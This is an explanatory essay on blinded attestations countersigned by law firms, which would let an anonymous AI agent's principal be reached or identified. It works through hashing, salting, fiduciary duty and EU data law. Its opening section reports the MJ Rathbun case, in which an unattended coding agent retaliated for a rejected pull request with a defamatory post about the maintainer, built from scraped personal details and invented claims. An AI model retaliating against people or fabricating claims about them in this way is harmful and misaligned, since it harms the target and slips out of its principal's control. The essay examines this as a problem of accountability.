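# Countersigned blinded attestations and the accountability of anonymous AI agents

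## What problem does an anonymous AI agent pose for the people it deals with?

A countersigned blinded attestation is a signed digital statement about a person that leaves out the person's name. A law firm countersigns it to confirm that it has seen the matching version with the name and will take legal inquiries. *Data Cooperatives for Identity Attestations* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2023) proposes the arrangement for traders in digital assets and users of social networks who want to prove something about themselves but stay anonymous until somebody has a legal reason to know more.

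AI agents raise a similar difficulty. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions, such as buying goods or submitting code, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Its counterparty is whoever it deals with, such as a seller, a platform or sometimes another agent. The counterparty often sees only an account name, not who the principal is. This hardly matters until the agent does damage, as one did in February 2026.

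### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. He described his encounter with an AI agent in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Coding agents had been swamping the project with poor contributions, so the maintainers had begun to require that any new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change. An agent that went by MJ Rathbun then used the account crabby-rathbun to submit a request on GitHub, the site where the project's developers work, offering a small speed improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act by itself over long periods. Shambaugh closed the request.

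Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recorded the agent's reply, which linked to a blog post about Shambaugh and advised, "Judge the code, not the coder." The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition. The agent had searched the web for personal information about him and mixed what it found with invented details. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

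Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Nobody did for several days, and in that time he worked from public GitHub data. A reader sent him a method for extracting the account's activity, and he used it to compile a 59-hour record, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, which showed the account acting at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. He took the record as good evidence that the software was running unattended, but he could not tell from it who had started the software or with what instructions.

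The operator came forward after six days without giving a name. Shambaugh's fourth post reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

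Shambaugh could check very little of this. The operator published the file of plain-English instructions that had shaped the agent's character, and most of it matched a version on the agent's blog. But the operator could also write to that blog, so the match proves little. Shambaugh had no logs beyond GitHub's. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person had posed as one. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* notes that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, so better evidence is unlikely to turn up. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer as unknown.

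### Two interests

Shambaugh thinks the division of blame between operator and software matters less than people suppose, because easy, untraceable harassment is harmful either way. That seems right for the public, but a court might care a good deal whether the operator was malicious or merely careless, and nobody can question the operator, the only person who knows. People harmed by an agent need someone answerable partly so they can find out what happened.

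Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that people will deal more readily with an agent if they can expect some recourse when it harms them. They compare this to ride-hailing, where passengers get into a stranger's car partly because the company has checked who the driver is. An honest principal can therefore also lose business if counterparties treat every anonymous agent as a likely nuisance.

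Still, a principal may have good reasons not to be named to every seller and platform. Hardjono and Pentland point out that putting a trader's name and address on a public blockchain could endanger the trader's physical safety as well as their privacy, since criminals can read it too. Chan and colleagues worry about doxxing (publishing someone's private details, usually to invite harassment) and about protecting whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas who would keep quiet under their own names. In a more ordinary case, a company whose agent collects price quotes may not want suppliers to know who is asking before they answer.

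The conduct of Shambaugh, the injured party in the Rathbun case, is an argument for the operator's side. He had found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. Well before the case, he had removed his own details from data brokers' sites. He wanted the operator to be answerable, but evidently did not think this required giving a name to an angry crowd.

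The two interests conflict directly only if being answerable requires being named to everybody. Chan and colleagues use the comparison of a car's licence plate, which a bystander can note and a registry can connect to a person. They stress that an agent can likewise be tied to a legal identity without making that identity public. Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable", which is perhaps a little strong, since internet providers can already give information about their users to criminal investigators, and GitHub may well hold something useful about an account. But Shambaugh, a volunteer with a blog, could not get that information.

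### Contact, service and identification

"Reaching" a principal can mean three things. Contact means getting a message to the principal. Service means delivering legal papers to the principal, or to a person entitled to receive them, in a way that a court accepts as valid. Identification means learning the principal's name.

Shambaugh got contact, after six days and on the operator's terms, but neither of the others. Contact was useful because it brought him an explanation, and after he asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account went quiet. For a misdelivered order or a bug in an agent's code, contact may be all a counterparty needs. It is nearly useless against a principal who reads the message and does nothing. A lawsuit ordinarily cannot proceed until the defendant has received formal notice, and an unsigned blog post gives a claimant no address to send it to.

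One of these degrees can be present without the others. A claimant may know exactly who a person is but have no way to get a letter to them. A lawyer may also have authority to accept papers for a client whose name the other side has not learned, so service could in principle come before identification. How far courts will accept this is a legal question that the scheme's design does not settle. Hardjono and Pentland make the law firm the first point of contact for legal inquiries, which is a smaller commitment than accepting service of a lawsuit.

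It also matters who learns the principal's name. The name can go to a judge, to the one business with a claim, or to the whole internet, and a principal who dreads being named publicly may not object to a judge knowing.

When someone makes contact as the operator, the recipient has to check that the claim is true, because anybody could make it after a story like this one. Shambaugh asked the operator to send him a message containing a unique key, a string of characters that nobody else would guess, and then to post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled an account could do both, so the test shows control without revealing a name. It doesn't show that anything else in the message is true.

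### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

People use "anonymous" loosely for several conditions. Strictly, a person is anonymous when observers cannot tell which of many possible people did something and have no lasting label for whoever did it. A person is pseudonymous when they act under a steady name that is not their legal one. MJ Rathbun was a pseudonym. Nobody outside knew whose agent it was, but everybody could see that the same account had offered the code and linked to the attack, so the name gained a reputation. A person can be both anonymous and pseudonymous at once, to different people. Hardjono and Pentland describe a social-network user who is pseudonymous to followers and anonymous to everyone else.

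Unlinkability means that observers cannot tell that two acts came from the same source. The Rathbun account's acts were all linked to one another, which is why Shambaugh could reconstruct 59 hours of its activity. Separate accounts would have helped, but small writing habits can also reveal a source. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's post used curly apostrophes while the agent's posts used straight ones, and he took this as a sign that the operator had written the text in a word processor and pasted it in. The same kind of habit could link two texts that their author wanted to keep separate.

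Unlinkability is the strongest of the three protections for a principal, because a seller cannot build a profile from purchases it cannot connect. It can also put counterparties at risk, since after banning one agent they cannot tell whether the next has the same owner. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that advertised 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human users behind the agents, an average of 88 agents each, and the site had no way to verify an agent's identity.

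Hardjono and Pentland think people ordinarily need a "temporary hold" on disclosure that lasts until a legal demand arrives, and they do not aim for unlinkability.

### What the proposal is made of

Their scheme uses two common cryptographic tools and a good deal of ordinary law.

A *digital signature* does for a document roughly what Shambaugh's unique key did for a message. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short code from the document, and anyone with the public key can check that code against the document. Suppose a school signs a file that gives a pupil's mark as B. If the pupil changes the B to an A, the check fails, and the pupil would need the school's private key to produce a code that passes. A valid signature shows that somebody with that key signed exactly this text, but it does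 not show that the text is true.

A *hash* is a fingerprint of a file, made by a formula that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used formula SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one. Nobody can run the formula backwards to recover the text, but anyone can guess the text and check. A person who suspects that it is "hello" can hash that word and compare the results, so a hash hides a long, unpredictable text much better than a short, obvious one.

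An *attestation* is a digitally signed statement by one party about an attribute of another, such as age, place of residence or income bracket. A woman who wants a car loan might give the lender a statement of her income bracket, signed by an organisation that holds her bank records. The lender checks the signature and decides whether to trust the organisation. Hardjono and Pentland liken this to the letters of introduction that travellers used to carry.

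A *fiduciary duty* is a legal obligation to put another's interests before one's own. For example, a trustee who manages a child's inheritance may not lend the money to her own business on easy terms. In the 2023 proposal, a data cooperative vouches for people. Its members own it, and it manages their personal data for their benefit and owes its fiduciary duty primarily to them. This gives members a reason to trust it with their names, but it gives less reassurance to a stranger whom a member has harmed, because the cooperative must put the member's interests first.

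An AI agent's principal would first join a data cooperative, which knows who its members are. At the principal's request, the cooperative signs two versions of an attestation, one with the principal's name and one without. A law firm compares them, keeps copies and countersigns the nameless one. The agent presents that version to the counterparty, who learns some attribute of the principal and the identity of the law firm. If the agent does harm, the counterparty turns to the firm, which can look up the principal. Hardjono and Pentland describe the steps from member to law firm, but they do not discuss agents that act for members and treat automated accounts mainly as a nuisance for networks to filter out. Putting an agent between principal and counterparty is therefore an extension of their proposal. Chan and colleagues partly support it by suggesting that a trusted intermediary could hold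 the identity behind an agent, though they add that it remains to be seen how this would work. If matplotlib had required such an attestation before looking at anybody's code, Shambaugh could have written to a law firm on the day of the attack, though the operator might simply have sent the agent to a project that did not require one.

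## What is a data cooperative, and why would anyone believe what it says about a member?

In the countersigned scheme, only the data cooperative vouches for what an attestation claims about a member. The law firm checks that the two versions of the attestation match, but if the attestation puts an agent's principal in a certain income bracket, the counterparty has only the cooperative's word for it.

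### How the model works

Hardjono and Pentland set out the model in *Data Cooperatives* (2019) and restated it in a 2021 book chapter and the 2023 paper on attestations. They were worried about how much data and power a few companies had gathered. Their precedents were the trade unions and credit unions (customer-owned savings and loan institutions) that people formed against earlier concentrations of power. In one of their examples, a ride-hailing driver who sees only her own earnings cannot tell whether they are low for her routes, but drivers who pool their records can work it out.

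Each member owns the copies of their data and keeps them in a *personal data store*, which the cooperative can host or the member can keep elsewhere. In several industries, the law already lets people request their records, including medical histories, card and bank transactions, and phone companies' call and location data. Software can collect these records automatically, or the member can upload files by hand. The member can also delete data, suspend access to a store, or keep several stores. The members run the cooperative under bylaws that they all accept and that determine who may use the data and for what.

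Hardjono and Pentland adopt an MIT method called Open Algorithms, in which an outsider sends a program to the data store and receives only the answer, not the data. The cooperative vets each program before it runs. Answers describe groups by default, and an answer about one person requires that person's informed consent.

An attestation is an answer about one person. In the 2019 paper's car-loan example, the lender wants proof of income and spending over the last five years, which in the United States it would normally get from a credit-reporting company such as Equifax. Instead, the member asks the cooperative to run the calculation and sign the result, and the lender can ask for more until it is satisfied. The cooperative may issue an attestation only on the member's instruction. The attestation should expire quickly, carry its own terms of use, and serve a single purpose, such as one loan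 of a given type and amount. In the 2023 paper, the recipient can also ask the cooperative to re-validate an attestation, in case the cooperative has revoked it before it expires.

### Letters of introduction and key signing

Hardjono and Pentland think a community is a better source of information about a person than the person alone, which is why they call the attestation a digital letter of introduction. Their modern precedent is PGP, an encryption program from 1991. Anyone could publish a public key labeled "Alice", so PGP users signed one another's keys to confirm who owned them. Groups held signing ceremonies, usually after dinner at meetings of the body that sets internet standards, where everyone in the room could see who vouched for whom.

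Both comparisons are somewhat too favourable to the cooperative. Someone who wrote a letter of introduction normally knew the traveller. Someone who signed Alice's PGP key vouched only that the key was hers, not that she paid her debts. A cooperative with 100,000 members will know nearly all of them only through their files, which makes it more like a credit-reporting company than a village. A cooperative of 60 drivers in one town might know its members personally, but an attestation from so small a group would also make the member much easier to identify.

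### What the records can show

Ordinary records give evidence of all the attributes that Hardjono and Pentland mention: age, place of residence and income bracket. A medical file usually includes a date of birth, phone location data show where someone spends their nights, and bank statements show salary payments. How far to trust the result depends on how the records reached the store. The 2019 model allows both direct feeds from a bank, which are hard for the member to alter, and statements that the member downloads and then uploads, which are fairly easy to doctor.

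Gaps are harder to deal with than forgeries, because members are allowed to leave things out. Suppose a man receives his salary at one bank and owes a great deal to another, and he connects only the first to his data store. The cooperative could properly attest to his salary, but not that he has no debts. In general, it can be more confident that something happened than that nothing else did. Even the salary could be faked, since a friend could send him €2,000 on the first of each month and get it back through an account the cooperative cannot see. A careful cooperative would attest to what it observed, such as monthly payments from the same employer over two years, and leave the lender to draw the conclusion.

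Some things are not in the records. Bank statements could not have shown that MJ Rathbun's operator would leave an agent to run unattended, and they cannot show whether an agent is following its principal's instructions. If somebody enrols under a false identity, the cooperative may issue well-documented statements about a person who does not exist. That weakness matters a good deal for anonymous agents, because a counterparty may not care about income brackets and may only want to know that the cooperative has identified a real person behind the agent.

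### Loyalty to the member

The cooperative's fiduciary duty to its members should make a counterparty uncomfortable. A credit-reporting company sells its reports to lenders, so it has a commercial reason to keep them satisfied, while a cooperative has a duty to the borrower.

A cooperative's fiduciary duty to its members does not allow it to lie for them, just as a lawyer's duty to a client does not allow the lawyer to deceive a court. The cooperative is more likely to mislead a counterparty by leaving something out. It attests only when the member tells it to, so the counterparty sees only the facts that the member chose to show. It may also fail to disclose that an attestation is out of date. Suppose it attests in March that a member lives in Spain, and in April her location data show that she has moved to Brazil. The cooperative can revoke the attestation, but Hardjono and Pentland do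 not say when it must, and the member may well prefer that it didn't.

The cooperative owes its duty to all its members, and if lenders catch it in one false statement, every other member's attestations lose value. This gives it a reason to refuse a dishonest member, though a much weaker one when the false statement is unlikely to be discovered.

Hardjono and Pentland take their idea of the duty from Jack Balkin, a law professor who proposed treating companies that hold people's data as *information fiduciaries*. He argues, according to Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), that the law already imposes special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on doctors, lawyers and accountants, and should impose similar duties on companies such as Facebook and Google towards their users.

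Khan and Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from exploiting users' data, so a duty of loyalty to users would either be weak or undercut the duty to shareholders. They also fear that the idea breeds complacency about large platforms' power and distracts from stronger public regulation. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) takes Balkin's side and replies to the objection from corporate law. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) give a practical version of this reply. They want the companies that build and deploy AI agents to owe users a duty of loyalty, and they point out that firms in health care and finance already owe such duties to patients and clients, and that these duties sometimes override what the firms owe to shareholders.

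The shareholder objection is weak against a data cooperative, because the members are the owners. The worry about complacency is more relevant, because a seller who is reassured by the word "fiduciary" on an attestation might forget that the cooperative owes that duty to its members, not to the seller.

### What a false attestation would cost

Hardjono and Pentland write that the cooperative "stands behind" an attribute it signs, but they do not say what it would owe to a person who relied on a false one. In the general law, the House of Lords held in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) that somebody who carelessly gives false information can be liable to a person who reasonably relies on it, even if the two have no contract. An advertising agency had asked about a customer's finances, and the customer's bank had replied that the customer was sound. The customer then failed and the agency lost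 about £17,000, but it lost its case against the bank because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

The facts are close to those of an attestation, since a bank that had reason to please a customer vouched for that customer to a stranger. The outcome is a warning to counterparties, because a cooperative could put a similar disclaimer in the terms of use that accompany each attestation. American courts commonly limit this kind of liability to the people, or the fairly small group, whom the speaker meant to inform. A lender named in a single-purpose statement would probably qualify. A shop would have a harder case if an agent gave it the same all-purpose attestation it gave a thousand other shops. The EU is stricter in one respect. Its eIDAS regulation, on electronic signatures and related services, makes providers that issue electronic attestations of attributes liable for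 damage they cause by intentionally or negligently breaking its rules. A cooperative that issued attestations as a paid service might well count as such a provider.

None of this would have helped Shambaugh much. If the operator's attestation had given a correct age and country, the cooperative would not have lied, and his complaint would have been about what the agent did. Small losses are another problem. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits alone would enforce their duty of loyalty poorly, because users seldom see a breach and each loses little by it. Much the same is true of a seller misled about a buyer's income bracket.

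An auditor could check a sample of attestations against the underlying records and catch what individual victims miss. Hardjono and Pentland want regulators to oversee data cooperatives roughly as they oversee financial institutions, which would presumably include such inspections. But the records must still exist when the auditor checks them. Members of the 2019 cooperative can delete their data, and the design in *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) goes further by letting members leave at any time with all their data, while the organisation keeps no copy. This is good for privacy, but it also lets a member who obtained a false attestation remove the evidence. To be auditable, a cooperative would have to keep the records behind each attestation for some period after issuing it, and members would have to agree to that when they joined.

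Reputation is the remaining pressure on a cooperative to be truthful. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* relies on it because enforcing fiduciary duties in court is slow and expensive, whereas members who feel betrayed can leave. This protects members, but a member has no reason to leave a cooperative that describes them too favorably. Counterparties would have to apply the pressure themselves by refusing the signature of any cooperative whose statements had proved false. They could do so only if they shared what they had learned, and blinding makes that harder because a seller who does not know the buyer's name cannot easily discover that the buyer's attestation was wrong.

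### Data cooperatives in practice

This pressure has had little chance to work, because few data cooperatives have much of a record. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) finds that organisations founded as data cooperatives are "still largely in the developmental stage". MIDATA and Salus, the best-known in health, date from 2015 and 2017 according to Public Seminar's *Data Cooperatives for Pandemic Times*, and Salus exists to share health data for research. Driver's Seat, which did roughly what the 2019 paper imagined for ride-hailing drivers, has moved to a research group at Princeton. TRANSFER, a digital art gallery, planned to become a data cooperative of artists in 2025 under Colorado's cooperative law.

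Older cooperatives, such as credit unions, have the large memberships. About 4,500 American credit unions have over 142 million members in total, and Hardjono and Pentland argued in 2019 that their federal charters already allow them to act as data cooperatives. Pentland told MIT Sloan that several states had asked credit unions to look into the idea, and explained the lack of progress by saying, "Credit unions are conservative." Some have since begun to pool data through the Credit Union Data Exchange, formed in 2023. The exchange removes identifying details and lets credit unions compare results across regions, which is nearly the opposite of vouching for an individual. Hardjono and Pentland name no cooperative that issues identity attestations, and there seems to be no prominent example.

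*Data cooperative*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, notes that some organisations that call themselves data cooperatives are not legally cooperatives. A counterparty would therefore need to check that the members own and govern the issuer before treating its cooperative status as a reason to trust it.

### The legal position in Europe

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 is unusual in naming data cooperatives. It treats their services as a kind of *data intermediation service*, which connects people who hold data with people who want to use it. Providers must notify a national authority, which some companies found too rigid, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*.

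In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package, which would repeal the Act and move a lighter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could use an official EU label. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) defends the change by arguing that compulsory rules had imposed unnecessary costs on a young market. The draft's definition of a data intermediation service does not single out cooperatives. To register, a provider would have to keep a log of its intermediation activity and act in people's best interest when it helps them exercise their rights over their data.

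The national governments settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now have to negotiate with the Parliament. Two weeks earlier, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the Parliament's groups were still far apart. A draft opinion from the Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI, 2026) would strengthen the safeguards on intermediaries' transparency, security and accountability. The 2022 Act stays in force until the two sides agree.

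*The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, criticises the voluntary scheme because compulsory registration was supposed to back the label with enforceable duties. The gap is wider for a counterparty, because the June draft's conditions for registration include no check that what a provider states about its users is true. A provider that keeps breaking the rules would lose the label and its place on the register, but this penalty would not affect a cooperative that had never registered.

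## How is a blinded attestation made, countersigned and used?

A cooperative's statement about a member normally names the member. To omit the name, Hardjono and Pentland add a law firm and a short exchange of documents between it and the cooperative.

### From request to countersignature

The member asks the cooperative for an attestation that shows only a chosen attribute, such as her income bracket. The cooperative writes a plain attestation that names her and a blinded attestation that omits her name and includes a hash of the plain one. It signs both and sends them in confidence to the law firm.

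The firm checks that the two versions show the same attribute, that the timestamp is valid and that the hash is correct, which it can test by hashing the plain attestation itself. If all three checks pass, it countersigns the blinded attestation and returns it to the cooperative for the member to use. The firm keeps copies of the plain, blinded and countersigned attestations so that it can later answer questions about who the member is.

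Hardjono and Pentland write at one point that the law firm performs the blinding, but in their step-by-step account the cooperative removes the name and the firm checks the result. The second arrangement seems better because the firm can catch the cooperative's mistakes. They don't list a check for other details that could identify the member, such as the name of a small employer, though a careful firm would presumably do one.

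The scheme needs no new cryptography, and several existing formats would work for the attestation. Hardjono and Pentland illustrate one that combines an X.509 attribute certificate, a standard format for signed statements about someone's attributes, with the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a standard way to package signatures.

### What the signatures mean

The cooperative vouches for the attribute by signing the attestations. By countersigning, the law firm asserts only that it has seen a matching pair of attestations, both signed by the cooperative, and that the cooperative has authorised it to be the first point of contact for legal inquiries about the member. The firm's role is much like that of a notary who witnesses the signing of a contract but is not responsible for the promises in it.

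*Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)* (Housley, 2009) defines a countersignature as a signature on another signature. The law firm would therefore sign the cooperative's signature on the blinded attestation, not the attestation itself. This still protects the text, because any change to it would invalidate the cooperative's signature. But Housley warns that someone can countersign without having seen the text, so a countersignature alone doesn't show that the firm compared anything or that it will answer letters. The firm would have to state both in writing, perhaps in a published policy that the countersignature refers to.

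In CMS, the cooperative's signature also doesn't cover the countersignature. Anyone can remove the countersignature and leave a blinded attestation with a valid signature from the cooperative, so a seller who wants a law firm to write to has to check for both signatures.

### Alice buys some map data

Suppose Alice Moreno wants to buy map data from a company that lets customers pay at the end of the month. The company wants evidence that she can pay, but she would rather not give her name. She belongs to the Mesa Data Cooperative, whose law firm is Hale Price (both invented). Most of the field names below follow the attribute certificate format in *AC Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, 2010). The hash would go in an extra field, which the format allows.

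| Field | Plain attestation | Blinded attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Alice Moreno, born 14 May 1988 | Blank |
| Issuer | Mesa Data Cooperative | Mesa Data Cooperative |
| Serial number | 20417 | 20418 |
| Validity | 1 to 14 December 2026 | 1 to 14 December 2026 |
| Attribute | Income of $50,000 to $75,000 | Income of $50,000 to $75,000 |
| Hash of the plain attestation | None | A string of 64 characters |
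| Signature | Mesa Data Cooperative | Mesa Data Cooperative |
| Countersignature | None | Hale Price |

Alice sends the seller the countersigned blinded attestation. The seller checks each signature against the signer's public key, sees that the attestation has not expired, and sells her the data. When she has not paid by January, the seller writes to Hale Price and quotes serial number 20418, and the firm finds the matching plain attestation in its archive.

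If Hale Price agrees to reveal the name, it can give the seller the plain attestation. The seller can then hash it and compare the result with the hash it has held since the sale. If the firm had substituted another member's name, the hashes would differ. Hardjono and Pentland mention the hash only as something for the firm to check, but this later check is probably more useful to a seller, who would otherwise have to take the firm's word for who the customer was. The check works as long as the cooperative cannot prepare two plain attestations with the same hash, one for Alice and one for Bob, and nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

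The hash ties the attestation to Alice, but it doesn't show that Alice was the customer, because a copy of her attestation works as well as the original. A dishonest employee of the seller could show a copy to another company, and Hale Price would then receive complaints about purchases Alice never made. The IETF, which sets internet standards, addresses this problem in its 2025 standard for SD-JWT credentials. The issuer can include the holder's public key in the credential, and the holder then proves at each use that she has the matching private key.

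Hardjono and Pentland describe no such step. It would be easy to add, since Farrell's format can identify a holder by the hash of a public key. Alice would need a new key for each attestation, or different sellers could recognize her by the key she reused. Even without a key, two sellers who receive the same attestation can compare copies and see that they have the same customer.

### Asking the law firm

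The recipient of a countersigned attestation can ask the law firm whether the cooperative has revoked it and who the member is. Hardjono and Pentland describe these questions for digital asset exchanges, which must collect customers' names under payment rules, but a seller of map data could ask them too.

The firm can't say whether an attestation has been revoked unless the cooperative tells it about each withdrawal, and Hardjono and Pentland do not describe how the cooperative would do this. Each inquiry also tells the firm where the member has been using her attestation. The IETF warns of the same leak when a recipient checks a credential with its issuer. One way to avoid the leak is to make attestations expire so quickly that nobody needs to ask whether they have been revoked. Farrell notes that certificates that last only hours can be useful without a way to revoke them.

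Quick expiry creates a different problem if the firm stops answering questions about an attestation once it expires. Alice's expired on 14 December, and the seller had no complaint until January. Expiry should stop her from using the attestation again, but the firm should still have to answer questions about a sale made while it was valid. Hardjono and Pentland expect the firm to answer "any future queries" about identity from its archive, but they don't say how long it must keep the archive.

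They are vaguer still about when the firm should give the name. They write that an exchange's request "may be honored" if the exchange is in a jurisdiction compatible with the law firm's. Elsewhere they say anonymity lasts until a legal demand arrives, but in their discussion of social networks it lasts until somebody requests disclosure through the law firm. The difference matters to Alice because a letter about an unpaid $300 bill is a request, but few lawyers would call it a legal demand that they had to obey. Hardjono and Pentland set no test for choosing between these readings. They also don't say what evidence the seller must bring, who at the firm decides, or whether Alice hears about the request before the firm answers it, so a seller cannot predict what a letter to the firm will achieve.

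### Who knows what

After the sale, and before anyone contacts Hale Price, the information is spread as follows.

| | Alice's name | Her income bracket | Her bank records | Her purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mesa Data Cooperative | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as she has shared them | Only if someone tells it |
| Hale Price | Yes | Yes | No | No, until the seller makes an inquiry |
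| Seller | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The seller doesn't learn Alice's name in this example, but a delivery address or payment card would reveal it, which is why she buys a download on account. The seller does know which cooperative she belongs to, and that can itself reveal something about her. The IETF gives the example of a drug rehabilitation centre that issues vaccine certificates, where the issuer's name suggests that the holder may have a substance use disorder.

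Hale Price is in the most sensitive position, because it can connect the name to the purchase as soon as the seller writes. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) considers a different scheme, in which an independent custodian such as a law firm keeps a confidential list and releases it under agreed rules. People who use a single custodian have to trust an organisation that can inspect, alter, suppress or leak what it holds. In the blinded scheme, the hash mostly protects against alteration, since the seller would notice a changed record. It does not stop the firm from ignoring the seller's letter or letting somebody copy the archive.

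A leak would be worse than the loss of an ordinary client list, because the cooperative signs every plain attestation, so a thief could prove to a buyer that the records were genuine. The IETF advises everyone who handles signed credentials to keep them no longer than necessary, but allows exceptions for purposes such as legal audits. The countersigned scheme has to rely on such an exception, because without the archive the firm could not answer a question about identity on its own.

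### Guessing the name from the hash

The seller also holds a hash of a document that contains Alice's name, and it can try to guess that document's contents. The blinded version shows the issuer, the dates and the income bracket, so the seller would have to guess only her name, her date of birth and the plain attestation's serial number.

Suppose the seller buys a list of the names and birth dates of 250 million people, close to the adult population of the United States. For each person, a computer fills in the plain attestation as the cooperative would have written it and hashes the result. The entry whose hash matches is Alice's. At a billion hashes per second, the whole list takes a quarter of a second, and a single high-end gaming graphics card can compute more than 20 billion SHA-256 hashes of a short text per second.

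The serial number hardly slows this search down, because the blinded attestation is number 20418 and 20417 is an obvious guess. Even if the number could be anything up to a million, the search would take 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The seller also has to reproduce the document's layout exactly, but could learn it by joining the cooperative and requesting its own attestation. Someone who already suspects that the customer is Alice needs only her date of birth and a few tries.

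Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, described this weakness on the FTC's blog in 2012, explaining that a laptop could hash all one billion possible Social Security numbers in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. By 2024, FTC staff said it would take seconds. They also cited the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that shared its users' hashed email addresses with Facebook. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that this was how Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

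To stop this attack, the cooperative generates a fresh 128-bit random number for each attestation and includes it in the plain version but not the blinded one. The seller must now guess the number as well as the name. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers, and trying them all at a billion hashes a second would take roughly 10^22 years for each of the 250 million candidates. The law firm can still check the hash because it receives the plain attestation, which contains the number. The seller can check it too if the firm later discloses that attestation.

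Engineers call such a number a salt. Password systems often store the salt openly beside the hash, which would be useless here. Felten made this correction in the comments under his post, where he said that the added value has to be secret and that somebody has to protect it. The IETF standard for SD-JWT credentials likewise requires unguessable salts, with a new one for every claim, and recommends at least 128 random bits. If Mesa used one number for all its members, the seller could start guessing everyone else's attestations once Alice's plain attestation was disclosed.

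Hashing the cooperative's signature along with the text would also work. Even if the seller reproduced the text of Alice's plain attestation exactly, it could not compute the right hash, because it could not produce the signature without the cooperative's private key. The random number is still safer, because it works whether a programmer takes "hash of the plain attestation" to mean the whole signed file or only the text inside it.

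Hardjono and Pentland leave both possibilities open. They write that the blinded attestation carries a cryptographic hash of the plain one, but they mention no random value and do not say whether the hash covers the signature. The X.509 format does not settle the matter either, because Farrell requires serial numbers to be unique but not random, so a cooperative may simply count upwards. But a serial number can be up to 20 bytes long, which leaves room for 128 random bits. If the plain attestation had such a serial number and the blinded one did not reveal it, the number would serve as the salt. This fix is easy, and an engineer who knew the IETF standard would probably include it by default. A cooperative that took the 2023 description literally, however, might issue blinded attestations whose hidden contents anyone with a mailing list could work out.

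### Attested handles on a blockchain

On a decentralised social network, users sign up with different providers, which pass posts to one another. A provider has not checked who another provider's users are, so it may be forwarding a bot's output. Hardjono and Pentland propose that the user obtain a countersigned attestation that carries her handle, say @mapsbyalice, instead of her name.

Before she posts anything, her provider stores the attestation on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Whenever she posts, the provider adds a hash of the post and a pointer to her attestation. Another provider that receives the post hashes it, looks for the same hash on the blockchain and follows the pointer. It can then consider the attestation when deciding whether to forward the post, and if a dispute arises, it can find the law firm's name in the readable part. Since the blockchain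 is public, someone the account has defamed could also find the firm, even without having dealt with the account.

The record does not prove who wrote a post. Alice's provider computes the hash and makes the entry, and she signs nothing herself, so a dishonest or hacked provider could attach her attestation to a post she never wrote. Requiring Alice to sign each post would prevent this. Hardjono and Pentland do allow the attestation to include a recovery key in case her account is stolen. Alice can use the key's private half to alert all the providers, and her own provider then records a new attestation.

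The filter against bots is also fairly loose. An attested handle shows that a member of the cooperative stands behind the account, not that the member writes the posts. The procedure also doesn't limit the number of handles per member. Somebody with 88 agents, the average Wiz found on Moltbook, could request 88 attestations, and only the cooperative and the law firm could see that they belonged to one person.

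A guessable hash exposes Alice to the seller if it's in the seller's files, but to everyone if it's on a public blockchain, where the cooperative can't recall it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) strongly discourage putting personal data on a blockchain as plain text, and Alice's income bracket beside her handle would probably count as personal data. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, a hash without a salt or secret key is also generally insufficient protection under the guidelines.

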